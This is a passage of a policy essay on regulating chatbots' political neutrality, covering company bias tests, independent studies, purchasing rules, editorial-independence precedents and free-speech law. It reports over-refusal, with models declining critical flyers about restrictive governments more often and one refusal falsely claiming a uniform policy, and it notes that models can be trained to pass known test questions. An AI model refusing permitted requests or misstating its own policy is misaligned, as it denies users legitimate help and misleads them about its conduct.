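Voter ID is an easy example because some of the evidence counts against each side. But nearly all the evidence indicates that fraud did not decide the 2020 presidential election, and a chatbot that gave both answers equal support would mislead its users. The word "due" in "due impartiality" lets British broadcasters avoid this problem, and a chatbot rule could be similarly flexible. It could require chatbots to follow the evidence on questions of fact, summarize competing views fairly on questions of value, and give equal help to people who ask for a one-sided speech, whichever side they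 favor. The regulator would then have to decide which questions of fact are settled, and politicians would fight hard over that power.

A chatbot's answer can be accurate and still favour one side. Helming and Marsh, in *Chatbots & Democratic Decisionmakers*, give two replies to a question about the best way to reduce traffic congestion. One recommends charging drivers because it is efficient, and the other recommends better public transport because it serves all income levels. Both are factually defensible, but they point a minister towards different policies. Similarly, an accurate answer on voter ID could favour either side, depending on whether it opens with fraud or with excluded voters.

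In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Berkeley researchers Yang and Luo (2026) try to avoid choosing a definition of neutrality themselves. They call an answer neutral if it wins as much approval as possible from groups with opposing views while keeping that approval balanced. An answer on voter ID laws approved by 70% of supporters and 68% of opponents would do better than one approved by 90% and 30% respectively. This method works in any country and doesn't assume that politics runs from left to right. But people can approve of a comfortable falsehood, so it is better suited to whether voter ID laws are good than to whether they cut turnout.

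### The companies' own tests

OpenAI built its test around the ways a slanted answer might look in ordinary use. It wrote about 500 questions, covering 100 topics in five versions each, from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. The neutral question on immigration asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and the economy. The charged conservative version begins, "Our country is being invaded". According to OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), the company's GPT-5 model then checked each answer for five faults:

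- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the slant in the user's question
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering one side where several are legitimate
- refusing to answer without a good reason

Each answer got a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than earlier ones. These scores are hard to interpret, because even the answers OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity didn't score zero. The comparisons between questions are more informative. The models stayed close to objective on neutral and mildly slanted questions but not on charged ones, and charged liberal questions reduced their objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

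OpenAI also applied the method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. Most people ask ChatGPT about recipes, homework and code, so a regulator would want the rate among political answers, which OpenAI did not give. If one answer in a hundred were political, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. At a billion answers a day, OpenAI's estimate would allow for up to 100,000 biased answers daily.

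Anthropic's test, published a month later, measures equal treatment. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests that ask for the same thing from opposing political perspectives. The pairs cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task, such as persuasive essays, stories and jokes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers on whether the model engaged equally with both requests, whether it acknowledged opposing views and whether it refused. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score low on even-handedness.

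Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The top four are too close to rank. The test conditions also differed, because Claude, Grok and Llama ran with their system prompts while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic acknowledges that a system prompt can appreciably change the result, and Claude's contains explicit instructions to be balanced. GPT-5's 89% is a score for the bare model, which few members of the public ever use.

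Anthropic's account also shows how much steering goes into a balanced answer. Since early 2024, the company has trained its models on written traits, including one about answering so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Hidden instructions would continue under an impartiality duty, and some companies would have to write more of them.

### Models grading models

Both companies used their own models to grade the answers. Anthropic checked for favouritism by having other models grade some of the same answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with OpenAI's GPT-5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85% of the time. The two models' scores for the chatbots also correlated fairly well (r = 0.86), although six chatbots is a very small sample for a correlation.

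The graders disagreed most over Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one answer seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. More grading would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what even-handedness means.

Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between people with different politics. Companies train their models on much of the same text, so two graders can share a bias. If both rate a mildly liberal framing as neutral, they will agree and both be wrong. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which compares articles in xAI's encyclopedia with Wikipedia's, tries to reduce this risk by using graders with different leanings: Claude, Grok, the Chinese model DeepSeek and the French model Mistral. This helps, but it relies on earlier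 studies to establish which way each grader leans, and those studies disagree about Grok.

People could judge the answers instead. Yang and Luo recruited 7,434 people, who made 208,152 evaluations of answers to politically charged questions taken from Reddit. By their measure, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal, while Grok's did not. A company can't repeat a study that large every time it edits a prompt. In an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business, the political scientist Andrew Hall suggests surveying small groups of users from time to time and training AI graders on their responses. The graders' standard of neutrality would then at least come from the public.

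### What independent tests found

In June 2026 the Washington Post tested the models behind several popular chatbots, basing the test on more than two dozen political questions that researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford had written to resemble what people might ask. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that the model behind ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer, and only right-leaning arguments in one. Gemini offered both sides in more than 90% of its answers. Even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average.

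Researchers led by Chalmers University of Technology reached a much milder conclusion before Sweden's 2026 election. They gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues and compared the stance of each of the roughly 148,000 resulting texts with the parties' positions. The university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that no party benefited. GPT's texts were mostly neutral. Grok stood out on migration, crime and gender.

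| Test | Task | OpenAI's model | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Paired requests from opposing sides | 89% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| Yang and Luo | Charged questions from Reddit, rated by people | Leans liberal | Doesn't lean liberal |
| Schaul | Policy questions that users might ask | Almost only left-leaning arguments | More left-leaning arguments than right-leaning |
| Chalmers University of Technology | Writing tasks on Swedish issues | Mostly neutral | Clear outlier on three subjects |

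Some of the disagreement may reflect real changes in the models, since the tests used different versions and companies change their models often. But the methods differ at least as much. A model can do well on Anthropic's test because it writes equally good essays for both sides when asked, and badly on the Post's because it gives only liberal arguments when a user asks an open question, without either test being wrong. Chalmers compared models with Swedish parties, and the middle of Swedish politics might look left-wing to many Americans. The middle is also a political position, and an impartiality rule would not obviously favor it over any other.

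OpenAI left web search out of its test because separate systems choose the sources, which is a large omission for voters asking about current candidates. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, examined 168 election answers from seven chatbots in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the answers cited at least one site that looked like a local newspaper but had partisan backing, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard sells labels for news sources, so it profits from concern about them. Even so, an answer could pass every test of wording and still depend on a campaign's own publicity.

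### Washington's purchasing rule

The US government already has a political neutrality rule for chatbots, though only for those it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which President Trump signed that July as Executive Order 14319, requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means putting accuracy and objectivity first and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that developers must not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

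The exception makes this a much weaker duty than the British one. The order also lets a company satisfy the requirement to be open about ideological judgments by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents. Suppose a supplier's prompt included the line "Describe voter-ID laws as election-security measures". The supplier could arguably comply by showing the agency that line, without changing how the chatbot describes the laws. If the agency then put the chatbot on its public website, citizens might never see the line, even though the principle refers to what is accessible to the end user.

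Russell Vought, the White House budget director, turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, makes them request four things from any supplier: its policy on acceptable use, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report biased answers. As Neumann and colleagues point out, the summary documents don't usually include system prompts. An agency may ask for more if it thinks it necessary, including:

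- the system prompt and any instructions that a reseller has added
- the kinds of answer that filters block
- changes made to satisfy a foreign government
- the results and methods of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts

Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. If a supplier breaks the terms and doesn't fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the supplier for removing the system. The guidance doesn't cover national security systems, and it expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

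Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting suppliers evaluate themselves and for scrutinising existing contracts too lightly. Neumann and colleagues point out that agencies may ask for a prompt and for tests of the model's answers, but that nothing requires anyone to check whether the prompt does what it appears to do.

The order also has a political lean. It attacks "diversity, equity, and inclusion" at length and names it as the example of an ideological dogma, but gives no conservative example. Vought's guidance is an improvement because it quotes the same principle without those words. But suppliers can read both documents, and they know who decides on their contracts. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* warns that political pressure on chatbots to please the administration by leaning conservative would undermine trust in them. A government that enforces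 neutrality as a customer can influence companies without finding that any of them broke a rule.

### Brazil's ban on voting advice

In March 2026, Brazil's Superior Electoral Court adopted a narrower and stricter rule, banning chatbots from giving voting advice. In effect, the ban requires impartiality in the "no opinion" sense, but only on the question of whom to vote for.

Tests have found bias in the voting advice chatbots give. Erikson describes how the Dutch data protection authority tested popular chatbots before the parliamentary election of October 2025. The chatbots vastly over-recommended two of the 15 parties, and the authority warned voters not to rely on them. Before the municipal elections of March 2026, it found that chatbots recommended local parties much less often than national ones, probably because they had less information about them. Either result could have arisen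 without anyone intending it. In Denmark, a team tested several leading models on statements from the quizzes that match voters with candidates. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the team concluded that chatbots are biased and that people should not use them for political advice.

Erikson nonetheless thinks Brazil went too far. The established matching quizzes mostly attract educated people who already follow politics, while a chatbot can explain a party's platform to anyone, at any level and any hour. A ban also needs a line between information and recommendation, and conversations will constantly cross it. "Which candidates support voter-ID laws?" is a request for information, but if the user has already said that voter ID is the only issue that matters, the same answer is close to a recommendation.

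Brazil's ban on recommendations may also miss most of the slant. In the Princeton study, the judges found an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the partisan differences came from emphasis. A chatbot could obey the ban and still describe one candidate more warmly than another. But a regulator can check compliance by asking the chatbot for a recommendation, which is far easier than measuring warmth, so the ban may be a reasonable compromise for the last weeks of a campaign.

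### Checking conversations that nobody else can see

A regulator can't replay a chatbot's answers as it can a programme, so it would have to draw conclusions from a sample. That sample can be small relative to the number of conversations, just as pollsters can learn about a country of millions by questioning a couple of thousand people. To reliably detect a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two independent sets of answers, an investigator would need roughly 1,600 answers in each, which software can collect in an afternoon. Making the sample resemble what people really ask and receive is harder.

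The simplest method is to ask the same questions repeatedly. During the 2024 presidential campaign, researchers at MIT asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day and collected more than 16 million answers (Fortune, 2025). If someone had added a partisan line to one of those models' prompts overnight, these tests might have shown the change by the next day. But they would not show what a chatbot tells a user when its answers draw on two years of their past conversations.

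Test accounts with invented histories could fill part of that gap. In *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, the economists Egorov and Sonin (2026) use a theoretical model to show that an investigator who separately varies what users say they want and what they say they believe can learn how far an AI's advice responds to the facts. In the model, political distortion does the most damage when users' stated wants and beliefs diverge. A regulator might therefore create a user who favours voter-ID laws but believes they cut turnout, and check whether the chatbot reports the evidence or plays it down.

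Volunteers can supply real histories, as the 160 ChatGPT users did, but they may not be typical. The company has the most complete records. A regulator could require it to run an agreed test on a random sample of its political conversations and have an auditor check the procedure, so that no official reads anybody's messages. The regulator should also keep some of its test questions secret and replace them regularly, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to do well on those alone.

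None of this would let a regulator rule on individual answers the way Ofcom rules on programmes, and regulators probably shouldn't try. Models vary their wording from one reply to the next, so even a well-run chatbot will produce some lopsided answers. A chatbot also can't make up for a slanted answer to one user by giving another user the opposite slant, whereas a broadcaster can balance one programme with another in the same series.

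A more workable duty would govern the operator's conduct. The operator of a very popular general chatbot could not instruct or train it to favour a side by default. The operator would also have to adopt a written policy on political answers, test the chatbot before each significant change, publish the results and correct any lean it found. Erikson proposes something similar for voting advice, with independent auditors checking company policies. A hidden order to oppose higher taxes would break the duty even if it had little effect on the answers. The operator would have to correct an unintended lean but would not be fined for it. Users could still ask for a one-sided speech, and a campaign's own chatbot could still argue for its side.

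The regulator would have to decide how much bias to allow, and no test yet has a natural cut-off. If the regulator had adopted Anthropic's measure in 2025 and set the pass mark at 90%, GPT-5 would have failed with 89%, a month after OpenAI reported that the model was its least biased yet.

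## Rules that protect editorial decisions from owners and governments

Testing a chatbot's answers for bias can detect an owner's order only after it has changed the answers, and only if the change is large enough to measure. Editorial-independence rules restrict the orders themselves, whether they come from an owner or a government. Newspapers and broadcasters have decades of experience with such rules, and much of that experience has been discouraging.

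### What European law protects

The European Media Freedom Act, which has generally applied since 8 August 2025, restricts governments more strictly than owners. Its text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law website, requires news providers to take measures "that they deem appropriate" to guarantee the independence of editorial decisions. Editors should be able to decide freely "within the established editorial line". An owner can therefore make a newspaper conservative, but should leave the editor to decide whether tomorrow's front page attacks a tax bill. The article that sets this requirement does not name anyone to check the measures.

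Member states and their media regulators, by contrast, may not interfere in editorial decisions or even try to influence them. A minister who phones an editor to get a story dropped would seem to break this rule even if the editor refuses.

Public broadcasters need more protection because the government usually helps choose their bosses and set their budgets. The act requires open appointments based on criteria set in advance. A government can dismiss the head of a public broadcaster early only in exceptional cases, and must give reasons that a court can review. Funding must be predictable, and a body free of political influence must monitor whether these rules are followed and publish the results.

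The act's preamble also warns that governments can "capture" media companies by steering state advertising to friendly ones. News providers must therefore publish how much state advertising money they receive each year. A government could have similar influence over an AI company that wants government contracts.

The European Commission can take a government that breaks the act to court, but it is too early to judge the act's results. In 2025 most member states were still adapting their national rules, and Hungary had asked the EU's highest court to annul the act.

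Most chatbots fall outside the act, which covers services whose main purpose is to provide programmes or press publications to the general public. An answer written for one person is neither. A newspaper's own chatbot might count as part of the newspaper, but this is untested. The act would matter more if an AI company tried to buy a newspaper. National authorities assessing the deal would have to consider the risk of the new owner interfering in editorial decisions, and any commitments the company offered.

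### Promises made at takeovers

In 1981, Rupert Murdoch promised to protect editors' independence in order to buy *The Times* and *The Sunday Times*. Britain's trade secretary, John Biffen, let the sale go ahead without the usual inquiry by the monopolies commission, saying the papers could not survive as they were. In return, Murdoch promised that the editors would control the papers' political opinions and that only they would give instructions to journalists. A group of independent directors would have to approve the hiring or firing of an editor. Biffen made these promises conditions of the sale, so breaking them was a crime.

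The undertakings faced their first test within a year, when Harold Evans, whom Murdoch had made editor of *The Times*, resigned under pressure in March 1982 after a bitter struggle. Evans said Murdoch had wanted more support for Margaret Thatcher's government and had broken the undertakings, which Murdoch denied. Because Evans resigned, the directors never had to vote on a dismissal.

No government prosecuted Murdoch. Ministers wanted the support of his newspapers, which may have made them hesitate. Documents released in 2012 showed that he had lunched privately with Thatcher a few weeks before Biffen approved the sale.

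The directors had some effect later. In 2013 they delayed John Witherow's appointment as editor of *The Times* for about eight months because they wanted assurances that Murdoch's company would not merge the two papers. Murdoch also told a House of Lords committee in 2007 that the law prevented him from instructing the two papers' editors, whereas at *The Sun* he decided which party to back. The undertakings may have restrained him even without a prosecution, though his own account is weak evidence. The government released the company from the undertakings in 2022.

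When Murdoch's News Corporation bought *The Wall Street Journal* in 2007, it agreed with the sellers to set up a five-member committee that had to approve the appointment or removal of the paper's top editors. No minister or regulator enforced this agreement. Four months after the takeover, the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure, and the committee learned of it too late to act. It complained publicly, then approved Murdoch's choice of successor.

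Both arrangements had the same weakness, because a veto over dismissals protects only an editor who refuses to resign, and owners can make staying unpleasant or leaving lucrative. The committee also shows that a veto is useless if the people who hold it learn of a decision only afterwards. Anyone with a veto over changes to a chatbot's prompt would therefore have to see each change before it went live.

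The *Journal* has nonetheless published stories that caused trouble for its owner. In July 2025 it reported on a birthday letter to Jeffrey Epstein bearing Donald Trump's name. Trump, who denies writing it, said he had asked Murdoch to stop the story, and then sued. The committee probably had little to do with the decision to publish, which depended more on an editor willing to run the story and an owner willing to be sued.

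Takeover promises can also give governments leverage over the media, as Skydance's promise of an ombudsman at CBS suggests.

### A code that allows partisanship

British newspapers don't have to be impartial, but most accept a duty to be accurate. The present system followed the Leveson inquiry, which the government set up in 2011 after journalists at Murdoch's *News of the World* hacked people's phones. Lord Justice Leveson recommended that the press create its own regulator and that a separate body, backed by law, approve it if it was independent. Most national papers instead joined the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), which has not sought that approval. Parliament passed a measure to push papers into an approved regulator by exposing them to higher legal costs, but no government put it into force, and Parliament repealed it in 2024.

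IPSO enforces a code that editors wrote. A paper may campaign, but it must take care not to publish inaccurate or misleading information and must distinguish comment from fact. In March 2016, three months before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, *The Sun* ran the headline "Queen backs Brexit". Buckingham Palace complained. IPSO found the headline significantly misleading and made the paper publish the ruling. In June *The Sun* told its readers on the front page to vote to leave, which broke no rule.

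The ruling came more than two months after the headline, but before the vote. IPSO can also fine a publisher up to £1 million for serious and systemic failures, but in its first ten years it never fined one. Its critics think a regulator funded by its members will always go easy on them. Its defenders point out that the alternative gives politicians some say over newspapers.

A similar code for chatbots would let an operator tell its model to argue against higher taxes, but not to exaggerate what they cost. It might still prohibit much hidden steering, because presenting the operator's opinion as neutral information fails to distinguish comment from fact. Corrections would be harder than in a newspaper, which can print them where the same readers will probably see them. A chatbot's operator would have to find and message everyone who got the faulty answer.

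### Who edits a chatbot

A newspaper's editor decides what to print, takes the blame for mistakes and can resign over an order. No single person does all of this for a chatbot. The model generates the words, but nobody can hold it responsible for them. The staff who write the behaviour specification come close to setting an editorial line, while an engineer who changes the prompt at night has power more like a night editor's. A business customer can then override both.

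The European act defines editorial responsibility as "effective control" over the selection of content and how it is organised. Under that definition, responsibility for ChatGPT's default answers on tax would lie with whoever at OpenAI can approve or reject changes to the Model Spec and the system prompt. Responsibility for a bank's hidden instruction not to mention regulators would lie with someone at the bank, even if the bank rents its model from OpenAI.

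German press law makes such control visible by requiring newspapers to print the name of the person responsible for their editorial content. A similar rule could require operators of the most popular chatbots to name the person responsible for each chatbot's political defaults. Anthropic's constitution credits its main authors, which is a start, but readers also need to know who can overrule them.

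### Controls inside the company

The owner of a popular chatbot could ask an engineer to add a line to its hidden instructions saying that the owner's tax plan would help everyone. Four safeguards could make such a request harder to carry out in secret.

Recording authorship would attach the engineer's and the owner's names to a line in the hidden instructions, along with the time and reason for the change. The owner could still order the change, but would have to expect that an auditor or a court might read the record. The record must name whoever asked for the change, because otherwise the engineer would take the blame.

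Under a two-person rule, a second person would have to approve a new line in a chatbot's hidden instructions before it took effect. Software companies already do this to catch mistakes. The rule works less well against an owner who can fire both people, so whoever reviews political changes should report to someone outside the owner's chain of command.

For chatbots, this protection might be a board with power over the behaviour specification. The board would approve the written policy on political answers and could block any prompt that contradicted it. The owner could still propose a new policy, but would have to do so publicly and wait for the board to meet.

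Finally, an engineer who refused to add the line, or who reported it to the board, would need protection from dismissal and from losing shares in the company. The protection would have to cover people who leave under pressure, unlike the arrangements at *The Times* and the *Journal*.

AI companies have pieces of this system.

| Safeguard | Closest thing in use | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded authorship | xAI publishes dated edits to Grok's prompts | The lines it blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts never appeared there |
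| Second-person review | xAI requires review of prompt changes | Somebody bypassed it in May 2025, and outsiders can't check the stricter version |
| Board with power over the specification | Meta's Oversight Board rules on social media posts | It has no such power over Meta's chatbot |
| Protection for staff who object | California and the EU protect some AI whistleblowers | A lawful order to slant political answers is probably not covered |

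Meta's Oversight Board is the most developed of these. According to its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the board's 20 or so members make binding decisions about individual posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta pays for the board through a trust that it doesn't control. The board can only make recommendations on general policy, though Meta must reply to them. A board for a chatbot would need the reverse, with binding power over policy, because a policy decision would affect millions while a ruling on one answer would hardly matter.

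OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual boards too. OpenAI has a committee that can delay the release of a model over safety concerns. At Anthropic, a trust whose members hold no company shares elects most of the directors. Both were designed with large-scale dangers from AI in mind, and neither is known to approve prompts or have a veto over political instructions.

The whistleblower laws have the same emphasis. California's law protects staff at the largest developers who report catastrophic risks, and the EU's protects people who report breaches of the AI Act. An engineer told to add "oppose higher taxes" to a chatbot's hidden instructions might not be protected by either law for reporting it.

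### An owner's right to a view

Owners have a serious objection to these rules. They paid for the company and bear its losses, and newspaper proprietors have long used their papers to promote their opinions. In February 2025 Jeff Bezos announced that the opinion pages of *The Washington Post*, which he owns, would defend personal liberties and free markets and leave opposing views to others. He was within his rights, though the opinion editor resigned and many readers cancelled their subscriptions.

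The safeguards allow this kind of ownership. Bezos set a general line and announced it, so readers could judge the pages accordingly or stop reading them. A chatbot's owner could likewise publish a policy that the chatbot favours free markets. The safeguards would prevent a secret order about a particular subject, especially one in which the owner has a personal stake.

A harder objection to answer is that independence merely moves power from the owner to the staff. Nobody elected the engineers and policy writers at AI companies either. They are a small group with similar education, and several tests have found that most leading models lean left by default. If these employees could ignore the owner, a conservative who bought an AI company to correct that lean might be unable to do so. Newspaper editors at least have a professional tradition and colleagues elsewhere who will criticise a lapse,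 while prompt writers have little of either so far.

Staff can also cause the problem. By xAI's account, an employee acting alone told Grok to ignore sources critical of Elon Musk. Independence from the owner would not have prevented that, but a second reviewer might have. This is a good reason to prefer rules about procedure to rules that favour one group over another. A rule that every political instruction must have a recorded author and a reviewer and fit a published policy would apply to owners and staff equally.

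### A government chatbot changes its answers

On 29 September 2026 President Trump launched America.gov, a website where an AI chatbot answers questions about the federal government. It runs on Grok and Google's Gemini. Within hours it had contradicted the president on the 2020 election, climate change and the price of groceries, and opponents were sharing screenshots. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reports that the site began giving different answers while Trump was still speaking at the launch.

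| When | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|
| 29 September, morning | Reported that official sources show no fraud that changed the 2020 result, and that grocery prices had not fallen sharply |
| Before the launch event ended | Declined "political questions", including whether Trump had been impeached or convicted of felonies |
| 29 September, afternoon | Declined the question about grocery prices |
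| 29 September, evening | Answered questions of this kind again |
| 30 September, morning | Declined to tell some users who won in 2020, but told others that Joe Biden did |
| 30 September, late afternoon | Told a reporter it had refused that morning that Biden won |

The entries on groceries and the first evening come from Legum's *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* (2026), a hostile account that says the administration censored the chatbot. Weissert's headline also blames the White House. Neither shows who changed what. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) is more careful and says it is unclear whether officials had altered the settings. On 30 September the chatbot was still rejecting Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever, which a thorough censor would presumably have stopped.

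The differences may have innocent explanations. In *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026), David Nesting, a former federal technology official, says such questions may be close to the model's limit for what is too political, so whether it replies is random. Gemini and Grok may also have different limits. The site stores some answers for up to two hours, so one user might get an old reply while another gets a new one.

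These explanations fit the second day better than the first. Chance can give two people different answers to the same question, but it is less likely to make the chatbot start declining several political subjects during a single speech. Stored answers can delay a change from reaching everyone, but they can't cause the change. The most likely cause of the first day's shift seems to be an edit to the prompt or a filter that was later softened. That is an inference from a few reporters' tests, though, and Rumman Chowdhury, who heads an organisation that evaluates AI, thought either chance or political guardrails could be responsible.

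A dated log of the chatbot's instructions would settle the matter. The chatbot declined to reveal them, the agency responsible did not immediately answer questions about the chatbot's guardrails, and the White House said only that it would keep updating the site. The federal purchasing rule on neutral AI gives citizens no right to see an agency's prompts.

An administration may have a decent reason to keep politics off a service website, since someone renewing a passport doesn't need opinions about a past president. But election results and impeachments are matters of official record. If a site is presented as a source of official information, the administration can't fairly treat them as commentary. The president can dispute the record elsewhere under his own name.

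The government plans to let people use the site, starting in early 2027, to complete forms and applications, including those for enrolling in Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. A hidden instruction might then affect whether someone learns about a benefit or an appeal.

Rules for public broadcasters offer a model for such a service. Even the United States, which has few of them, has a law protecting the professional independence of Voice of America, the broadcaster it funds for foreign audiences. But a court could protect its journalists from interference more easily than from losing their jobs. In November 2020 a federal judge relied on the journalists' constitutional rights to stop the Trump appointee who ran the parent agency from interfering in news decisions. In March 2025 Trump, back in office, ordered the agency cut to the legal minimum, and most of the staff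 were soon on leave.

A government could at least publish its chatbot's prompt, keep a permanent log of changes to it, and put both in the charge of a civil servant whom ministers cannot dismiss at will. The commercial reasons for secrecy barely apply, because the chatbot's sources are mostly public documents.

### China's content rules

In China the government sets the editorial line for private companies' chatbots as well as its own. Under the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, the output of services offered to the public in mainland China must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to overthrow the socialist system or harm the country's image. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

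A 2024 technical standard turned these phrases into tests. The company must ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It must also show that the model refuses at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. A chatbot that avoided politics altogether could pass that second test, so a third limits refusals to 5% of a set of questions that the model ought to answer, including some about China's political system, history and heroes. Together, the tests require the chatbot to discuss these subjects in an approved way.

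The standard also covers training data. A company must sample each source before using it and reject any in which more than 5% of the material is illegal or harmful, so the state's preferences enter the model before anyone writes a prompt. The European act forbids governments to do anything like this to news providers. The Chinese system is more precise than most Western proposals about what a chatbot must do and how to test it, but that precision doesn't make its content rules benign.

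### Models that won't criticise rulers

Models built outside China can show similar caution, even though Chinese law doesn't bind, for example, an American company answering a question from Australia. In March 2026 the Oversight Board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that actively punish criticism of the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States).

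Each place had four targets, such as the president by name and the government in general. The researchers made seven requests about each target and repeated every request five times. Two requests were for criticism (a protest flyer and a satirical limerick), three asked for a yes-or-no opinion, and two asked the model to justify or satirise violence. After technical failures, the researchers had 13,524 responses. They sent every request in English from an Australian internet address, with a bland system prompt and the cloud providers' extra filters switched off.

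The models refused 34% of requests for a critical flyer or limerick about the restrictive places, compared with 14% for the permissive ones. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of a refusal were about 8.6 times as high for the restrictive places, though with only ten places the plausible range is 2.8 to 27. Results also differed widely between models.

| Model | Refused, permissive places | Refused, restrictive places |
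|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

These figures follow the study's text. A separate table on Taiwan appears to have some of the Gemini and DeepSeek labels swapped.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five flyers against Trump and all five against King Charles, but none against Xi Jinping, the Saudi crown prince or the king of Thailand. Its refusal to write one against Turkey's president included the false claim that it applied the same policy to every political figure "regardless of country".

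The models refused to give opinions on restrictive and permissive governments equally often, at 41%, and when they did answer, they were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive ones, so they were not simply biased towards autocrats. They were also more likely to find no good reason to protest against the restrictive governments, but 57% of those replies mentioned risk, compared with 12% for the permissive ones. Risk may be a sensible reason to advise someone who lives in Riyadh to stay away from a protest there, but it makes little sense as a reason to refuse a flyer to someone in Brisbane. DeepSeek V3.2 differed from the other models in that all 60 of its usable opinions on China's leaders and institutions were favourable.

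Local laws don't fully explain the refusals either. Taiwan has strong protections for speech, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests for critical material about it, compared with 7.5% for the other places with permissive speech laws. The model may have learned to treat anything connected with China as sensitive. The Oversight Board could not tell whether the overall pattern came from training data, post-training or a deliberate restriction, but it found no government order behind the pattern. The Board tested the underlying models, so the finished chatbots may behave differently.

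The board wants AI companies to publish the requests they receive from governments, as some social media companies do, and to tell users when a legal restriction has affected an answer. If the companies were honest, this would expose orders and informal pressure, but not influence that involves no request. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study published in *Nature* that May, in which American researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English it replied that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on the definition. The researchers trace such differences to training text that governments have shaped, but found no evidence that any government had set out to influence chatbots. A ban on government orders would not prevent this problem, though a company could detect it by asking its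 model the same questions in several languages.

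## Free-speech limits on each kind of rule

In the United States, courts can strike down even a sensible rule about chatbots because it interferes with speech. The First Amendment bars the government from abridging the freedom of speech or of the press, and it protects companies as well as people. European human-rights law also protects companies' speech but lets governments restrict it for more reasons. In both systems, much depends on whose speech a chatbot's answer is.

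### The operator's speech, the user's right or nobody's speech

In 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself after months of conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which ran the chatbot. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. It compared the chatbot to computer-controlled characters in video games, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The Supreme Court has given video games full free-speech protection since 2011.

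Garcia's lawyers replied that output is speech only if a human meant to communicate something by it. The National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* describes the precedent they cited, a 1983 ruling about a talking cat called Blackie. Blackie's owners charged people to hear him and didn't want to pay for a business licence. The appeals court doubted that a cat had free-speech rights.

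Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed on 21 May 2025. She was "not prepared" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", according to a news report published by MTSU, a university in Tennessee. But she found that the company could rely on its users' right to receive that output. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls her analysis cursory, and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she was wrong. Both read a lot into a preliminary order that expressly left the question open. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* reports that the parties agreed to settle, so no appeals court will review the order.

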